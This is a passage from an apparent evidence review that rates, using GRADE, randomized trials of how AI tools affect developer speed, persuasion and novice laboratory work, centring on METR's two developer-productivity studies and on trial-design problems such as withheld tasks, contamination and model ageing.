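In a reply that Willison quotes, Rush says some earlier studies found speedups among developers with similar or less experience with the tools, so inexperience can't easily explain why this trial differed. He adds that over 90% of the developers had reasonable experience prompting AI models, which outside reviewers had considered the main skill. The expert forecasters knew how experienced the developers were and still expected large time savings. Rush accepts that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn, and the trial can't test that.

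People who rely on AI for years may also become slower without it, and a later trial like this one would then show a larger benefit from AI even if the tools were no better.

### Rating the question as tested

The claim that early-2025 AI tools slowed these developers uses zero as its threshold and loses nothing for indirectness.

Risk of bias does not lower the rating. Timekeeping errors seem minor, contamination would make a slowdown look smaller, and the dropped tasks would have needed to be extraordinarily slow to erase the slowdown. Overuse of AI could have added a few percentage points to the slowdown, but developers who used it normally also slowed down.

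Imprecision lowers the rating by one level. The interval excludes zero so narrowly that a different treatment of repeated developers, or a small bias from the dropped tasks, could bring zero inside it. The sample of 246 tasks is also well below Core GRADE's rule of thumb of 400 per group, and the effective sample is smaller still because the tasks come from 16 people. Publication bias is undetected, since METR sells no AI tools and has published the data. The certainty is therefore moderate, or in GRADE's wording, the tools likely slowed these developers. A stricter reviewer who also deducted a level for the dropped tasks and the lack of blinding would rate the certainty low.

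The rating rises to high for the claim that AI did not cut these developers' task time by 20%, the reduction they estimated themselves. That reduction is about five standard errors from the trial's estimate, and even an interval twice as wide would extend only to a 13% reduction. None of the biases seems large enough to have hidden a true 20% reduction. A reviewer who required 400 tasks per group would rate the certainty as moderate.

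### Rating "AI slows developers"

Becker and colleagues say they have no evidence that AI fails to speed up many or most developers, though headlines can easily turn the result into a claim about developers in general. A reader commenting on *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* argues that the result applies to all but the weakest programmers doing the most routine tasks. The participant who wrote the post thinks it would be a mistake to cite the result even three months later, because the models were improving so quickly.

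At least three mismatches between the trial and this broader claim would probably change the effect.

The first is expertise. The trial's data suggest that AI hinders people less when they know less about the task, so someone new to a project might well be faster with AI. Another reader in the same discussion replies that a small number of highly experienced people probably produce most of the valuable software. If so, METR studied the right group for forecasting AI's effect on research. But the claim being rated covers developers of every level, most of whom have not spent five years on one project.

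The second mismatch is that developers had to fit their changes into about a million lines of existing code with strict rules on style, testing and documentation. Becker and colleagues consider their results compatible with large speedups on small new projects. Most participants also chose fairly small, well-defined jobs. The participant from the LessWrong project says he left out large, open-ended work, though AI might have helped more with it, and some important tasks he didn't want to risk having to do without AI.

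The third is the tool. Developers in the trial mostly worked alongside one agent on one task. Burckhardt calls this "supervision mode" and says that recording the screen and timing each task encouraged it. He has since moved to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and does something else while it works. Waiting for AI took up only about 4% of the time in the recorded tasks, so removing the wait would not have removed the slowdown. But an agent that can finish a task unaided also saves the developer's own working time. After a second experiment with newer tools, METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026, although it calls its data on the size of the improvement very weak evidence.

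Together, these mismatches lower the rating by two levels. Imprecision lowers it by another, as it did for the narrower claim.

| | Early-2025 AI slowed these developers | Early-2025 AI did not cut these developers' time by 20% | For policy: AI slows developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | High | High | High |
| Risk of bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imprecision | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Inconsistency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
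| Indirectness | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Publication bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certainty | Moderate | High | Very low |

In July 2025, when the tools were only a few months old, the policy claim would have been rated low, because it would have lost one level for indirectness instead of two. Even then, the trial was much better evidence that developers misjudge AI's effect on their own speed than that AI slows them down.

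## The second developer experiment and the other randomized coding trials

The 2025 trial, in which AI slowed 16 experienced developers by 19%, tested tools that programmers soon replaced. Agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex spread among open-source developers that year. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to see how AI's effect was changing. On 24 February 2026 it announced that the data were unreliable and that it would redesign the study, mainly because a growing number of developers did not want to work without AI.

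### More developers at a third of the pay

METR (2026) kept the basic design of the first trial, randomly deciding whether AI was allowed on each task. It collected data from 57 developers, with a median of ten years' experience, on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten developers had been in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller, newer and less mature. METR paid developers $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

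| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI (95% interval) | A two-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 2 h 23 min |
| Second experiment, returning developers | 10 | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1 h 38 min |
| Second experiment, new developers | 47 | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1 h 55 min |

A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI. Both new estimates are negative, but both intervals include zero. The returning developers' interval is especially wide because there were only ten of them, and a gap as large as the one between 18% and 4% would often arise by chance.

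The average of the two groups, weighted toward the more precise estimate, is a 6% reduction in time, with an interval from a 16% reduction to a 5% increase. An independent analyst who refitted METR's equation to the public data also got 6%.

### The developers and tasks that never entered

METR had trouble recruiting and keeping developers because more of them were unwilling to do half their work without AI, even on tasks they chose themselves. One developer, whom METR had invited back from the first trial, was torn between wanting to help and liking AI too much to give it up. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

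Among developers who did join, 30% to 50% said in METR's surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The share of tasks they withheld is unknown. One developer avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

The first trial had a milder form of the same problem, since the participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* also held back some tasks. METR thinks the problem grew mainly because developers came to expect more from AI, and that the pay cut contributed. It can't separate the two causes because both pay and tools changed between the two trials.

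### Losses before and after the random draw

Withheld tasks and abandoned tasks both leave gaps in the data, but they damage a trial in different ways. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take five hours without AI. On six of them, AI saves half an hour per task. On the other four, an agent does nearly everything and the developer needs one hour per task.

| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Saving |
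|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 50 | 31 | 38% |
| Seven, with three of the four best for AI withheld | 35 | 28 | 20% |
| Six, with all four withheld | 30 | 27 | 10% |

The true saving across the developer's ten tasks is 38%, but if the developer submits only six of them, the trial will measure 10%. The trial is still fair because chance decides which of the six tasks get AI, and 10% is the right answer for those six. It is wrong only when applied to all ten. GRADE users therefore treat withheld tasks as indirectness, along with developers who refuse to take part. METR calls the same problem a downward bias because it wants to know AI's effect on all of a developer's work.

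Some developers in METR's experiment were less likely to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them.

Suppose a second invented developer submits 20 tasks, which are randomly assigned so that each condition has five easy tasks and five hard ones. Without AI, the easy tasks take two hours each and the hard ones take eight. AI cuts the time for every task by a quarter. If the developer finishes everything, the average is 5 hours without AI and 3.75 hours with it. If the developer gives up on three of the hard tasks where AI was forbidden, the average for completed tasks without AI falls to about 3.7 hours. AI then appears to save no time, although it helped on every task.

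Here the two sets of finished tasks are no longer comparable, so GRADE users would count the abandoned tasks under risk of bias. As in the first trial, METR's equation can correct for this only where developers accurately predicted how long those tasks would take.

Time records also became less reliable after tasks were randomly assigned. Developers often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and some found it hard to decide how much time to record. Leaving out too much of the time spent supervising the agent would make AI look faster than it was, while counting the whole wait would make it look slower. Some developers also reported that the quality of their finished work differed between conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. METR judged these problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks.

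### Very weak evidence about the size of the gain

METR believes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, partly because participants said so. It calls its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase". Developers removed some of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and the experiment did not measure what they removed, so the estimates apply only to the remaining work.

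How much this matters depends on data nobody collected. Suppose the submitted tasks show a 6% time saving and the withheld tasks resemble the one that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without, a 90% saving. The overall saving is then about 14% if withheld tasks make up a tenth of a developer's normal working hours, and 27% if they make up a quarter.

METR describes its estimates as a likely lower bound on the true gain. This assumes that AI helps most on the tasks where developers expect it to, which is open to question because developers in the first trial expected a large saving and were slowed down instead. But they were better at ranking tasks than at predicting the average, and the analyst who refitted the new data found modest support for METR's assumption. AI saved 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The support is only modest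 because the analyst reported no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it gave a larger difference.

The same analyst tried to estimate what a complete sample would have shown. The largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%. The analyst assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and that they resembled the tasks and the developer with the largest gains. This gave an overall saving of 20%. The assumed half is a guess, and the analyst deliberately chose values that favoured a large gain. But because the estimate uses figures from the submitted tasks, it can't account for withheld tasks unlike any of them, such as the one where AI would save 18 hours.

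#### Misreadings of the notice

Bowley (2026) warns in *METR's developer productivity research* about posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from ten people, its interval includes zero, and METR published it with the reasons not to rely on it.

*Vibe Coding* contains the opposite mistake. It describes the second experiment as leaving the original developers' estimate "essentially unchanged", and its results table lists −19% for the first trial and −18% for the returning developers. The −19% stands for a slowdown, but in METR's notice −18% means less time, so the estimate moved from 19% more time to 18% less. If the two estimates were independent, that change would be slightly larger than chance usually produces. But only ten of the 16 original developers returned, and the earlier figure is for all 16.

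METR has also used firmer language than its notice supports. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration", but also calls the trial method "now unreliable". The raw estimates alone don't establish any acceleration. The stronger wording makes sense only if one accepts METR's argument that the missing tasks and developers would have raised the estimate.

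#### Ratings for the second experiment

We rate two claims about the 57 developers as a group, using the combined interval from 16% less time to 5% more. The first is that AI saved time on the tasks they submitted. We lower its certainty by one level for imprecision, because the interval includes zero, and by another for risk of bias, because errors in recording time could have exaggerated the saving. We don't lower it for the abandoned tasks, because they would have hidden a saving.

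The second claim is that AI reduced the time spent on those tasks by less than 20%, the reduction that developers in the first trial believed they had achieved. The interval excludes 20%, so the claim loses no level for imprecision. The abandoned tasks do matter for this claim. They could have hidden a larger saving, so the claim loses a level for risk of bias.

| | AI saved time on the submitted tasks | AI saved less than 20% on them | For policy: current AI saves experienced developers time | For policy: current AI saves them less than 20% |
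|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | High | High | High | High |
| Risk of bias | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Imprecision | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Inconsistency | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Indirectness | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Publication bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certainty | Low | Moderate | Low | Very low |

If the withheld tasks, the absent developers and the newer tools all make the true saving larger, they give strong reason to doubt the second policy claim, that AI saves less than 20% of the time, but not the first, that it saves some time. The second claim therefore loses two levels for indirectness. A stricter reviewer who did not trust developers' judgement about which tasks suit AI would also deduct a level from the first claim and rate it very low.

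### METR's new designs

METR's notice lists six kinds of study that might work better, three of which would use random assignment. In the first, developers would take part for a short, intense period, possibly at higher pay, so that fewer would refuse or break the rules. In the second, METR would give everyone the same task, to do with or without AI. Developers could not withhold tasks, but the study would lose the main strength of the first trial, which was that developers did their own work.

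The third design would assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers in the AI group would have no reason to hold back tasks. But people who rely on AI would be even less willing to join a trial in which they might lose it completely, and comparing different people would give a less precise estimate. If developers' average task times varied with a standard deviation of about 50%, a trial of 57 developers would have an interval more than twice as wide as the combined one above.

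The other three plans are to analyse records of AI use, ask developers better questions, and test how well agents complete tasks alone. METR notes that Claude Code wrote about 4% of the code changes on GitHub in early 2026. Such figures measure how much people use AI, not how long the work would have taken without it.

Records of AI use also have a selection problem, in the opposite direction from the trial's, because people probably give AI the tasks it does best. METR (2026) illustrates this with an estimate, based on chatbot transcripts, that Claude cuts the time for a task by 80%. Under a standard economic assumption, that fivefold speedup on tasks that make up 11% of the work would raise output by only about 17%. METR thinks even that is probably too high, since the requests people send to Claude are unlikely to be typical of the wider groups of tasks they belong to.

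METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about how much AI increased the value of their work. Respondents estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's first trial, which measured a slowdown in a different group of people, was running in March 2025. METR staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed.

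Self-reported productivity gains have since grown much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR published an 11-week investigation of Anthropic in November 2026. Staff with access to the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This estimate came from informal polls and interviews, with no control group.

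METR also returned to random assignment that month, this time comparing two AI models. METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish edition of its research notes, describes a pilot dated 30 November 2026 in which every participant had eight working hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing AI model. METR randomly assigned participants to use Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6.

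Developers in such a trial don't have to give up AI, so they have much less reason to refuse. But unlike the earlier trials, the pilot can measure how much better people do with a newer model than with an older one, which is only indirect evidence of how either compares with working without AI. One could link the two comparisons if an earlier trial had measured the older model's advantage over no AI, but METR's second experiment did not produce a reliable estimate of it.

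### Other randomized trials of coding tools

The best-known early result came from GitHub, which sells the AI coding assistant Copilot. Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 developers to write a small web server in JavaScript and randomly gave some of them Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested the next lines of code. According to *Vibe Coding*, the exercise lasted about two hours, and those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster, with an interval from 21% to 89%. The result is too old to be evidence about current tools. It also comes from one short exercise in new code, and the seller of the product ran the trial.

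Google tested its own tools on harder work. Paradis and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 96 of its engineers to work with or without AI and estimated that AI cut their time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) includes a trial that also aimed to measure how three AI features affected the time spent on "a complex, enterprise-grade task".

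Cui and colleagues ran three much larger field experiments on Copilot during ordinary work, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company and lasting weeks instead of hours. Developers with Copilot completed 26.1% more tasks a week. The standard error was 10.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%, so the size of the gain is uncertain despite the large sample. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) also cites increases in weekly pull requests of 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

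In January 2026, Anthropic reported a trial that measured learning as well as speed. It assigned 52 engineers, most of them junior, to do exercises in a Python library called Trio with or without AI, then quizzed them on the work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could explain, and scored 17 percentage points lower on the quiz. The four people who relied on AI most heavily averaged below 40%, while five who asked it follow-up questions and requested explanations averaged above 65%. These groups are far too small to show that the way people used AI caused the difference, and their reasons for using it that way may also have affected their scores.

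The results of these trials are in different units. If developers work the same hours and the tasks stay the same size, a 26% increase in tasks per week means about 21% less time per task, since 1 ÷ 1.26 is about 0.79.

| Trial | Developers | Work | Outcome | Approximate change in time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 | One small new program | Time | −56% |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 at Google | One complex task | Time | −21% |
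| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 at three companies | Ordinary work | Tasks completed per week | −21%, by conversion |
| METR's first trial | 16 project regulars | Their own projects | Time | +19% |
| Anthropic | 52, mostly junior | Exercises in one library | Time and a quiz | Slightly less, not significant |
| METR's second experiment | 57 experienced | Their own projects, with some tasks withheld | Time | −6% |

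### Whether the trials disagree

METR's first trial is the only one in the table that found a slowdown. That result counts as inconsistency only if differences in the tools, people, tasks and outcomes can't explain it.

Better tools alone can't explain the pattern. Peng and colleagues tested the oldest tool in the table and found the largest gain, while the developers in METR's first trial had much stronger models and slowed down.

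Experience is a more promising explanation, partly because comparisons within trials support it. Peng and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced participants. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the gains in the Copilot field trials were mostly among junior developers, and that senior developers who knew their codebase showed little or no measurable speedup. Those senior developers are the group most like METR's 16 developers, so comparing the two groups reduces the disagreement to the difference between little or no measurable speedup and a 19% slowdown.

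A study by McKinsey, a consulting firm, doesn't fit this pattern. More than 40 of its own developers worked both with and without AI, and the less experienced ones were slower with it. *Vibe Coding* tries to reconcile this with the field trials by arguing that McKinsey measured the quality of work and Cui and colleagues measured the amount. That argument is weak, since McKinsey's finding was about speed, which should move in the same direction as the amount of work.

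The review's proposed explanation is that AI speeds up work on new code and that the gain shrinks or reverses in large, old projects. The results of Peng and colleagues' trial, which used a small program, and METR's first trial, which used million-line projects, both fit this explanation, but no study in the review was designed to test it. METR's second experiment offers a weak test. The 47 new developers worked on a wider range of projects, including newer and smaller ones, so they should have gained more than the returning developers if the explanation is right. Their estimated gain was smaller (4% against 18%), but the intervals overlap widely and both groups withheld tasks.

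The choice of outcome could explain some of the remaining difference between the trials. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* counts 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, while a single study typically uses five. Cui and colleagues counted completed tasks, so their result could be affected by developers splitting work into smaller tasks, which METR's design prevents.

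The opposite signs of the two results may also need less explanation than they seem to. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the first trial on the assumption that AI's effect varies between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, repeated trials could find anything from a 55% reduction in task time to a near tripling of it, even without any progress in AI. The probability that AI slows people down on average would be between 66% and 79%. These estimates depend heavily on the amount of variation seen in other fields, and nobody has run enough similar coding trials to check whether it applies to them. The reanalysis does show that a single trial of 16 people can establish little about how AI would affect another group.

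So the trials mostly measure different things, and only METR's two test how AI affects experienced developers working on their own projects. The second METR trial used tools several months newer, and developers withheld far more work from it, so the change from +19% to −6% doesn't count as inconsistency under GRADE. It therefore doesn't lower the ratings of the narrow claims about each trial.

Every trial in the table counts as evidence on whether AI coding tools speed up developers in general. That claim should lose a level for inconsistency, because one trial points the other way and the explanations for this are plausible but mostly untested. Publication bias is also a concern, because four of the six trials took place at companies that develop or sell AI coding tools, counting Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Anthropic did publish a result that reflected poorly on its product, which is some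 evidence against suppression. A reviewer who still strongly suspected that unfavourable trials had gone unpublished would deduct another level and rate the claim low.

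## The trials compared: blinding, comparator, size, attrition and rating

Researchers in biology, persuasion and software all ran randomized trials, but they differed in what they could hide from participants, how objectively they could measure the outcome and how many people they could recruit. The table lists the main trials and the claim each rating applies to.

| Trial | Who was blinded | Comparator | What was randomized | Attrition | Contamination | Certainty, question as tested | Certainty, question for policy |
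|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's laboratory trial | Investigators, analysts and most staff, but not participants | Internet without AI | 153 people | 16% left early or missed too many sessions | 4 of 76 controls admitted using AI | Very low that AI helped, high that it added less than 21.6 points | Very low that current AI adds less than 15 points |
| Zhang and colleagues' written biology tasks | Not participants; markers unclear | Internet without AI | 47 people (10 others alternated) | Not reported | Unclear | Low that AI raised scores | Very low that current AI adds 15 points in practical work |
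| *Levers* | Participants, to the AI's aim | Neutral chat or a written message | 42,357 people, many more than once | Up to 3.5%, but probably over half at one month | Little scope | High that AI changes attitudes | Moderate that it does so in everyday life |
| Petition experiments | Participants, to the AI's aim | Neutral chat | 14,779 people | 4.9% and 3.6% | Little scope | High that AI raises signing | Very low that it changes votes |
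| AI against expert persuaders | Persuadees, to whether their partner was an AI | Human persuaders | 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people | Up to 5.0%, and 31% at follow-up | Little scope | High that AI beat elite debaters | Very low that it beats experts in real campaigns |
| METR's first trial | Not developers | Same developers without AI | 283 tasks by 16 people | 13% of tasks | AI use in 3 of 54 recordings | Moderate that AI slowed them | Very low that AI slows developers |
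| METR's second experiment | Not developers | Same developers without AI | Over 800 tasks by 57 people | Unclear, and uneven for some developers | Unclear | Low that AI saved time on submitted tasks | Low that AI saves experienced developers time |

The table omits the Los Alamos pilot because it had only ten people and its evidence was of very low certainty on both questions. The election experiments contributed only to the rating for votes.

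### Blinding and measurement

Only persuasion trials can hide the AI from participants, because a novice in a laboratory or a developer at a code editor has to know the AI is there to use it. Even the persuasion trials hid it only partly. In the experiments against human experts, the AI's speed probably revealed it, and *Levers* hid only the AI's aim.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running studies of AI uplift in fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and education. The interviewees said that blinding participants is often infeasible, so the measured effect combines what the AI can do with what people expect of it. Whether this is a flaw depends on the claim. A company deciding whether to give its staff AI should count their expectations as part of the effect, because staff will have them at work too,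 but a government trying to learn how capable a model is should treat them as bias.

The problem is worst when the participants are the researchers. All five participants in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) were co-authors. They tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers, some with an AI agent and some by hand. They acknowledge that their hopes may have affected the result, and they published logs of their sessions, which let outsiders check what they did but not how hard they tried.

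Laboratory researchers can hide less than persuasion researchers can, but they compensate with blind, objective measurement, as Active Site did. Persuasion researchers usually measure the outcome with a slider that the participant moves. Petition signatures and donations come closest to combining both protections, because the researchers hid something and the participant had to do more than state an opinion.

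Attrition grows with the length of the study, from a few per cent in a short online conversation to 16% over eight weeks and 31% after several months. How much attrition weakens a trial also depends on the outcome measured. Active Site could count people who left as failing the tasks they hadn't finished, which is usually correct. There is no similar way to fill in the time for a task a developer abandoned, because nobody knows how long it would have taken.

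### The price of precision

Novices in the Active Site trial could spend up to 156 hours in the laboratory, about 1,000 times as long as the nine-minute conversations in *Levers*. The trial cost $1.9 million, or roughly $12,000 per participant. At that average, a trial with the 4,000 people per group that GRADE's usual settings require for such a rare outcome would have cost about $100 million. The real figure would be lower because most of the cost is fixed, but no funder is likely to pay anything close to it.

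Most studies are small for this reason. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees, and the median had 110 participants. Only three had more than 1,000. A trial with 55 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to about 75%, but would often miss smaller gains. Some developers' trials are smaller still. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies, including an Anthropic laboratory test with eight people and no reported statistical method.

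Money is only part of the explanation. Active Site's main outcome was a rare yes-or-no event, while a slider gives some information about every participant. METR gained precision cheaply by comparing each developer with themselves, but this didn't help it learn how much developers differ from one another.

### Why the policy ratings are lower

Indirectness lowers almost every policy rating in the table, and the drop is larger when the trial's question differs from the policy question in more ways. The attitude claim from *Levers* loses only one level because only the setting differs, while the claim about votes falls much further because the outcome differs too.

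The exception is METR's second experiment, where the mismatches all suggest that AI saves developers more time than METR measured. These mismatches strengthen the claim that AI saves experienced developers time, so they are no reason to lower its certainty rating, which stays at low.

### How quickly the tested AI goes out of date

The novices in Active Site's trial had their last session on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues dated their paper 18 February 2026, almost six months later. The novices had used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and by autumn 2026 Anthropic had released Opus 5.5.

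| Trial | Newest AI tested | End of testing | Age in October 2026 | Probable effect of newer AI on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025, for most tasks | 19 months | Weakens "AI slows developers" |
| *Levers* | GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and a March 2025 GPT-4o | May 2025 | 17 months | Strengthens "AI changes attitudes" |
| Active Site | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 14 months | Weakens "AI adds less than 15 points" |
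| METR's second experiment | Coding agents such as Claude Code | February 2026 at the latest | 8 months | Strengthens "AI saves time" |
| AI against expert persuaders | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2026 | 5 months | Strengthens "AI out-persuades experts" |

Reviewers could respond by rating the evidence down as the AI ages, or by dating the result and leaving its rating alone.

The precedent for rating down is the covid-19 antibody trials, which the guideline panel stopped relying on when the virus changed. Policymakers want to know about the AI that people can use now. If they see "high" beside a 2025 trial, they may never check which models it tested. Rating the trial down puts a warning where they are already looking.

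However, the antibody panel had laboratory tests showing that the drugs no longer neutralized the virus well. Reviewers of AI trials have much weaker evidence about how the effect has changed, mostly benchmark scores, and in 2025 strong scores led forecasters to expect far more laboratory uplift than the novices showed. GRADE also has only four levels. If reviewers lower a trial's rating by one level for every year of AI progress, a careful trial of 153 people soon gets the lowest rating, the same as a pilot with ten.

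Dating the result avoids these problems. The statement "Mid-2025 AI added less than 21.6 points for these novices" will be as well supported in 2030 as it is today. Paskov and colleagues describe uplift results this way, as the effect of a specific model, for a specific population and task, at one point in time. But the reader then has to judge whether 2025 still resembles the present, and a busy official is usually less able to do that than the reviewer.

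Using two questions allows both approaches. The rating for the question as tested should carry a date and stay as it is. The policy rating should fall as the AI ages, but only when newer AI probably makes the claim less true, so age counts against the Active Site policy claim but not the *Levers* one. The deduction needs a date too, because it grows over time.

Users change as well as models, so even a repeat trial with the old model would not get the same result. One of Paskov's interviewees pointed out that the same people would perform differently six months later because they would be more used to AI.

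The AI can also change during a trial. Another interviewee, who was designing a cybersecurity study, found that a publicly available model had begun to refuse more requests and that its earlier version was no longer available. If such a change reaches everyone in the AI group at once, Paskov and colleagues consider the comparison still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If it reaches only some participants, people in the same group receive different treatments. Active Site's researchers openly made a group-wide change in August, when they added GPT-5 and Opus 4.1.

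### Control groups without AI

Almost anyone can open a chatbot, so control participants may use AI too. This contamination is a constant threat in trials where participants work for hours or weeks with internet access. Persuasion trials have little of it because controls chat for only a few minutes, about an unrelated topic such as cats, and have no reason to look for a political chatbot.

Contamination shrinks the measured benefit in proportion to the share of controls who use AI. Suppose AI raises success by 20 points, but half the controls secretly use it as effectively as the AI group. The measured gain falls to 10 points, and the trial needs about four times as many people to detect it. In Active Site's trial, 4 of 76 controls admitted using AI, a rate that would reduce a 20-point gain by about 1 point.

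Blocking chatbots no longer guarantees a control group without AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, warns that search engines now include AI and that ordinary websites contain AI-written text. Active Site could block AI summaries, but not every page written with a chatbot. Some developers try to give controls roughly the online resources of 2023, which get harder to reproduce every year.

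Researchers will also have to decide what such a control group represents. Suppose five successive models each raise novices' success by 4 points. Trials that compare each model with its predecessor would find a 4-point gain every time, well below the 15-point threshold in the biology policy ratings, even though the total gain would be 20 points. One of Paskov's interviewees called this the "boiling frog" problem. Measuring the total gain requires a control group without AI.

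A company deciding whether to release the fifth model needs to know how much it adds to the fourth, which users could already get. That difference is only 4 points. A control group without AI would exaggerate the effect of the release, much as comparison with an excessive dose of haloperidol made the side effects of newer antipsychotics look mild. GRADE users would rate the no-AI comparison down for indirectness.

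A control group without AI may soon not represent anyone's ordinary work. Many developers already refuse to work without AI, and for those who agree, the comparison would include the disruption of losing a familiar tool. Trials comparing AI with no AI will still be useful for measuring how much people depend on AI, but employers will probably learn more from trials comparing two AI tools.

### What methodologists propose

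GRADE was designed to rate existing evidence. It doesn't explain how to run a trial of AI, and reviewers can't use it to recover details that the researchers left out. Three recent documents address parts of these limitations, but none has been in use for nearly as long as GRADE.

#### The interviews with practitioners

Paskov and colleagues held their interviews in July and August 2025. They list nine challenges and nine possible solutions, and rate how specific each challenge is to language models. Only the problem of a model changing during the study gets their highest rating. Other challenges, such as blinding and contamination, have precedents in other fields but are harder to manage with AI. The rest, including recruitment and the choice of outcome, are familiar problems that AI makes worse.

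Their main contribution to GRADE is a practical list of what to look for under risk of bias and indirectness. Some of the remedies are simple. Researchers can give controls restricted laptops, as Active Site did, or offer an amnesty at the end so that people can admit to using AI without losing their pay. They can also ask AI providers to keep one version of a model available throughout the study, and measure participants' skill with AI before assigning them so that the groups start with similar skill.

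The paper records experts' opinions and doesn't test these remedies, so it can't show whether they work. Of the 53 people the researchers contacted, 16 agreed to take part, and only one of those worked for an AI company, although companies run many of these studies. Some of the people giving the advice also run such studies, including co-author Shen Zhou Hong, who led the Active Site paper.

Paskov and colleagues conclude that no single uplift study can settle whether a system is safe and that policy should rest on several studies with different designs. Under GRADE, reviewers likewise rate the body of evidence. AI researchers rarely have more than one trial of the same question, so they mostly can't follow either recommendation yet.

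#### The 33 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), presented at a workshop on AI governance, is more prescriptive. Its 33 guidelines run from registering the study to sharing the data. They include reporting who was blinded in each role, tracking whether people used the AI they were assigned, and making the intention-to-treat analysis the main one. One guideline recommends presenting results in "GRADE-style evidence profiles", tables that list the effect, deductions and rating for each outcome.

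The guidelines' most demanding rule is that a new claim about AI's effects needs a P value below 0.005 to count as statistically significant, rather than the conventional 0.05. Chance alone would produce such a result less than one time in 200. The threshold is stricter because early studies in a young field set precedents, and because researchers can analyse data in many ways until something looks significant.

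Moving the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 increases the required sample by about 70% at 80% power. Active Site planned for 75 people per group, which gave it a 90% chance of detecting the gain it expected with a one-sided test at 0.05. To keep that 90% chance with a two-sided test at 0.005, it would have needed about 145 per group. For researchers with no earlier results, the guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which requires roughly 170 to 300 people per group, several times the size of the median study in Paskov's sample.

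The threshold and GRADE sometimes disagree about published results. A rough calculation from the confidence interval gives METR's first trial a P value of about 0.03, so the 19% slowdown would count as suggestive, which fits its moderate GRADE rating fairly well. Zhang and colleagues' result for novices passes easily, yet its certainty is low because the pooled figure rests mainly on answers from ten people who were not randomized. GitHub's test of Copilot on one short exercise also passes. The much larger field experiments by Cui and colleagues have a P value of about 0.01 and fail, unless a reviewer applies the guidelines' exception for very large preregistered samples. The P value measures only how easily chance could produce a result, so a strict threshold doesn't detect a poor comparator or an unrealistic task.

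The guidelines are more useful for writing claims, because they offer a template for stating the population, the AI, the effect with its interval, the comparator and the period. Filled in for Active Site's trial, it would read: "Among 153 novices doing laboratory tasks, assignment to mid-2025 AI models caused an estimated change of 14 fewer completions per 1,000 (from 50 fewer to 107 more), compared with the internet alone, over eight weeks." The template ends with a warning that any broader claim, such as "AI slows developers" for METR's result, needs more evidence.

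The template has no place for a threshold, though, or for how sure the reader should be, and GRADE supplies both. According to the guidelines, nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. They advise expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses them to design studies or inform policy.

#### STREAM

The standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for what AI developers should disclose about their tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares developers' reports with the standard, confirms that the current version covers only benchmarks, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions. An appendix to the standard gives preliminary advice on human studies, based on interviews with people who had run them.

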